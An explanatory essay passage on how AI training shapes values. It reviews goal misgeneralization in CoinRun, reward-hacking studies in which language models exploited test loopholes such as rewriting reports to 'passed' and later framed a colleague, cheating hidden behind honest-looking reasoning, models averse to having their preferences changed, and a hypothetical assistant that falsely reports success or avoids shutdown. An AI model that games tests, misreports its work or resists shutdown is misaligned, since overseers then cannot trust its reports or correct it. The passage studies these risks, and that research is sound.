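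Lack of practice doesn't explain this. The agents in *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level, so the rewards didn't favor either one. Someone who watched the agents only during training could not have told which tendency they had.

Suppose that the designers had moved the coin in 5% of the training levels, and that an agent running to the right would have missed it in half of those. Going for the coin would then have earned an extra

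0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25

per level. (The numbers are invented.) Di Langosco and colleagues found that the more often the training levels had randomly placed coins, the less often the agent ignored the coin in the test. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that it was enough to vary the coin's position within the last 20% of the level. Agents trained this way could cope with a coin anywhere. *CoinRun* reports a different remedy, a method that let an agent keep learning on the new levels without any rewards, and that led it to pursue the coin.

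These agents were small networks that learned a single game. A language model has learned about coins from text, and someone can tell it the goal in words, so it might not make the same mistake.

### Language models that learned to cheat

Language models can learn to pursue a score instead of the task behind it, which is called reward hacking. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied models that learned to do this in the kind of training the company uses for its products. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) summarises their finding that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to behave badly in tests unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

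Nobody outside Anthropic could easily check whether this held more generally, because the company hasn't released Claude's network or the details of its training. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore repeated the experiment with four openly available models, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The models had to write programs, and earned most of their reward when a program passed its tests. The researchers deliberately left three loopholes. A program could make every comparison come out as equal, quit before the tests could fail it, or change the test report to "passed".

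In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most of the training settings the researchers tried. In another version, the instructions didn't mention loopholes, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described them. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

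The models cheated consistently, but their wider misbehaviour varied. Among the Olmo models that had learned about the loopholes from documents, the overall rate of misalignment ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65% in one training run and 15% in another.

Some of the misalignment may not have come from cheating. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised their rate of misalignment before they had earned any reward, an effect Anthropic's researchers had not found. One small Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when it went through the same training with the loopholes closed. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model became less misaligned.

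Golechha and colleagues also found a pattern that Anthropic had not described. When they penalised models for moving away from their starting point, as in the flattery calculation, some models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. These models showed less misalignment elsewhere than those that openly reasoned about cheating. The researchers suspect that the first group had mostly memorised the tricks, which might teach a model less about how to behave in general.

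Cheating is a clear example of a trained tendency, because it earned reward. Framing a colleague earned none in training, so it looks more like a by-product, such as Anna's fondness for lemon icing. A list of everything that training had rewarded would have included the cheating but not the framing, so even a complete record of the rewards might not be enough to predict how a model will behave.

Ordinary tests may not be enough to reveal misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model could then pass a test that lacks the trigger and still misbehave when the trigger appears.

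METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked another company seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked. Training that rewarded high scores might explain this behavior, but so could an instruction to do well on a test, so we can't tell from this incident alone how lasting the tendency is.

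### Asking a model what it prefers

Researchers can also study a model by asking it to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a list of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two of these at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model might tend to pick whichever option came first.

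They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. For example, if the parrot's average utility is 1 unit higher than the property right's, and both standard deviations are 1, the model will choose the parrot about 76% of the time.

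Larger models gave more consistent answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes sampled. These models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

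Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse than smaller ones to futures in which their preferences had changed.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models mostly ranked outcomes lower if these would give them power through physical force, which fits Heylighen's view that AI has no drive to dominate. But many models tended to give higher utilities to outcomes that would help AI systems like themselves to spread, which selection for usefulness doesn't obviously explain. The researchers call this part of their study preliminary, and the models could have picked up the idea from stories about AI.

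Critics doubt that such choices measure anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they let a model say it was indifferent. They also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

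Asking each question in both orders deals with one of these problems. If a model always answers "A", the two orders cancel out and it appears to be indifferent. But this doesn't help if a model has no real preference and the question forces it to lean one way. A slight lean can then turn into a dramatic exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives in a country is

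U = a × ln N + b,

and estimated a and b from the model's choices. If a is the same for two countries, one life in the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. Say that a is 0.1 and the b's differ by 0.23, and that a difference of 0.23 leads the model to choose the better option 59% of the time. The exchange rate is then e^2.3, or about ten to one. But the same model would choose to save ten people over one person from the same country only 59% of the time, since 0.1 × ln 10 is also 0.23. It would have only a slight bias between countries and almost no sensitivity to the number of lives. (These numbers are invented. If GPT-4o is more sensitive to numbers than this, its bias must be stronger.)

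*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also finds that a model's stated preferences depend on how someone asks for them. But it points out that people are inconsistent too, so anyone who wants a model to stand in for people should ask whether it is less consistent than they are. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reversed their preferences between bets when the question changed, and we didn't conclude that they had no preferences. Khan and colleagues compared the effect of format on models with the differences between countries, not with the effect of format on people, so their result doesn't show that format affects models more than it affects people.

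### Whether a ranking affects anything else

A model could choose consistently between "A" and "B" without those choices influencing its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven more recent models. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes such as policies or the number of lives saved in different countries. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking.

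Next, the researchers asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that its work was for a competition and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, then judged pairs of entries. The researchers also varied the instructions in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could detect the difference.

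| First version of the instructions | Second version | How often the first version produced the better work |
|---|---|---|
| Promised an outcome the model ranked high | Promised one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged the model to do well | Didn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Called the model "world-class" | Called it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promised a harmful outcome | Promised nothing | 40.5% |

The models worked no better for outcomes they had ranked high, as far as the judges could tell. The margin of error ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a large effect is unlikely but a very small one is possible.

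The rankings could still be preferences. Anna might prefer her employer to donate to a children's hospital rather than a golf club, but she would probably write the same quarterly report either way. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. An assistant like Anna's gives advice all day, so its preferences could matter to her even if they never made it work harder.

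The models may have given no weight to the promise because they didn't take the sponsor seriously. But promising a harmful outcome made their work worse, so they can't have ignored the consequences entirely. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid. So in this experiment, a tendency that training had probably reinforced affected the models' work, while the rankings from their own choices didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the harmful outcomes may also have been much worse than anything the models had ranked low.

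Whether consistent choices would show that a model has values depends on how we define values and preferences. For Heylighen, a value is a systematic preference, so measuring a model's choices is enough to show that it has values, provided the choices are sufficiently consistent. Our working definition of a preference also requires an internal ranking that helps explain the choices. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence of such a ranking. They could predict a model's utilities from the activity inside its network, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models.

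A value in our sense must also have a particular kind of origin, which consistent choices can't establish. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resembled each other, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, a model may have taken its ranking from what people wrote, much as Anna took her love of honesty from her grandmother. But its choices would be just as consistent if a company had rewarded that ranking directly. To tell which origin the ranking had, we would have to compare versions of the model from different stages of training, or train a model on different text.

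### How training differs from evolution

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that training shapes AI models differently from how evolution shapes animals. If so, comparing training to an ancestral environment could mislead us. Natural selection acts on genes, which shape how an animal learns by setting such things as the initial layout of its brain and what it finds rewarding. What the animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and selection changes the mix of genes in the next generation only slightly. Each step of training an AI model, by contrast, adjusts the same network that produces the model's behaviour, and the next step builds on the result.

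Pope argues against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did in a very short time by evolutionary standards. He thinks humans advanced so quickly because culture began to preserve what each generation learned. Since training already preserves what a model learns, he sees no reason to expect a similar jump from the same cause.

His distinction matters for values too. If Turner is right, genes have trouble accessing the concepts a brain will later learn, so selection has to work through simple signals such as sweetness. Training can adjust any part of a network, including the parts that hold its concepts. It also shapes behavior directly, whereas in the optimal reward framework selection does so indirectly, by picking a reward function and leaving the learning to the agent. Training is therefore more like Anna's childhood than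 her ancestors' evolution, and a model's tendencies may be more like her fondness for birthdays than her taste for sugar.

Critics argue that Pope's account of evolution is too simple. Many animals learn from their parents and neighbours, so not everything is lost when a generation dies. One critic adds that we may still use evolution as evidence about other things even if we can fully explain one event in human history. If we rejected every comparison whose mechanism differs in some way from AI's, we would lose nearly all comparisons with the past.

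The game CoinRun gives more direct evidence, at least about values. Researchers trained an agent by adjusting its network directly, with no genes or generations involved. They gave it the correct reward, and it still learned to run to the right. Any process that keeps what works in one set of conditions can leave behavior in other conditions undetermined, so the argument doesn't depend on an analogy with evolution.

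Pope's distinction does weaken another part of the comparison, the idea that trained tendencies must be as hard to change as evolved ones. The foragers' descendants needed hundreds of generations to lose their taste for sweets, but a company can retrain a model. It can also expose the model to altered conditions before anyone relies on it, whereas our ancestors had no exposure to confectionery while their tastes were evolving.

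### Predicting what an assistant will do

Suppose a company trains Anna's shopping assistant in a simulated shop that never runs out of anything. Simulated customers rate the assistant highly whenever it reports that an order is complete, and the report is always true. Anna then uses the assistant in a real shop, where the lentils have sold out.

If the company asks the assistant whether it would rather report a failed order honestly or pretend it succeeded, it will probably choose honesty, and might do so a thousand times in a row. By Heylighen's definition, honesty would then be one of its values, and we would expect it to tell Anna about the lentils. But "report what happened" and "report success" earned the same ratings in training. If we think of the assistant's behavior as a trained tendency, we can see that it could have learned either one, but we can't tell which.

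Under Millikan's approach, the tendency is for whatever result led training to favour it. If we count true reports as that result, an assistant that lies about the lentils is failing at what its tendency is for. This is a reasonable way to describe the fault, just as it is reasonable to say that the CoinRun agent's tendency was for getting coins. But it doesn't help us predict the fault, because the agent ran past the coin regardless of what its tendency was for.

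Heylighen's point about self-maintenance leads to a different prediction, that an assistant that never had to keep itself alive has no evolved reason to object if Anna switches it off. But if staying on had regularly helped it to finish orders and earn ratings in training, it might still have learned to avoid being switched off. Researchers could test for this by giving it a chance to prevent the shutdown and recording what it does, without having to decide whether it has feelings about being switched off.

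The company could empty some of the simulated shelves and give low ratings to false reports, which is the same remedy as moving the coin. If honest reports then received higher ratings than false claims of success, training would favour honesty. The company should also test the assistant on tasks unrelated to shopping, since the models that learned to cheat at programming sometimes framed a colleague. But the company can only change the conditions that somebody thinks of, and Anna may be the first person to ask the assistant for lentils during a strike.
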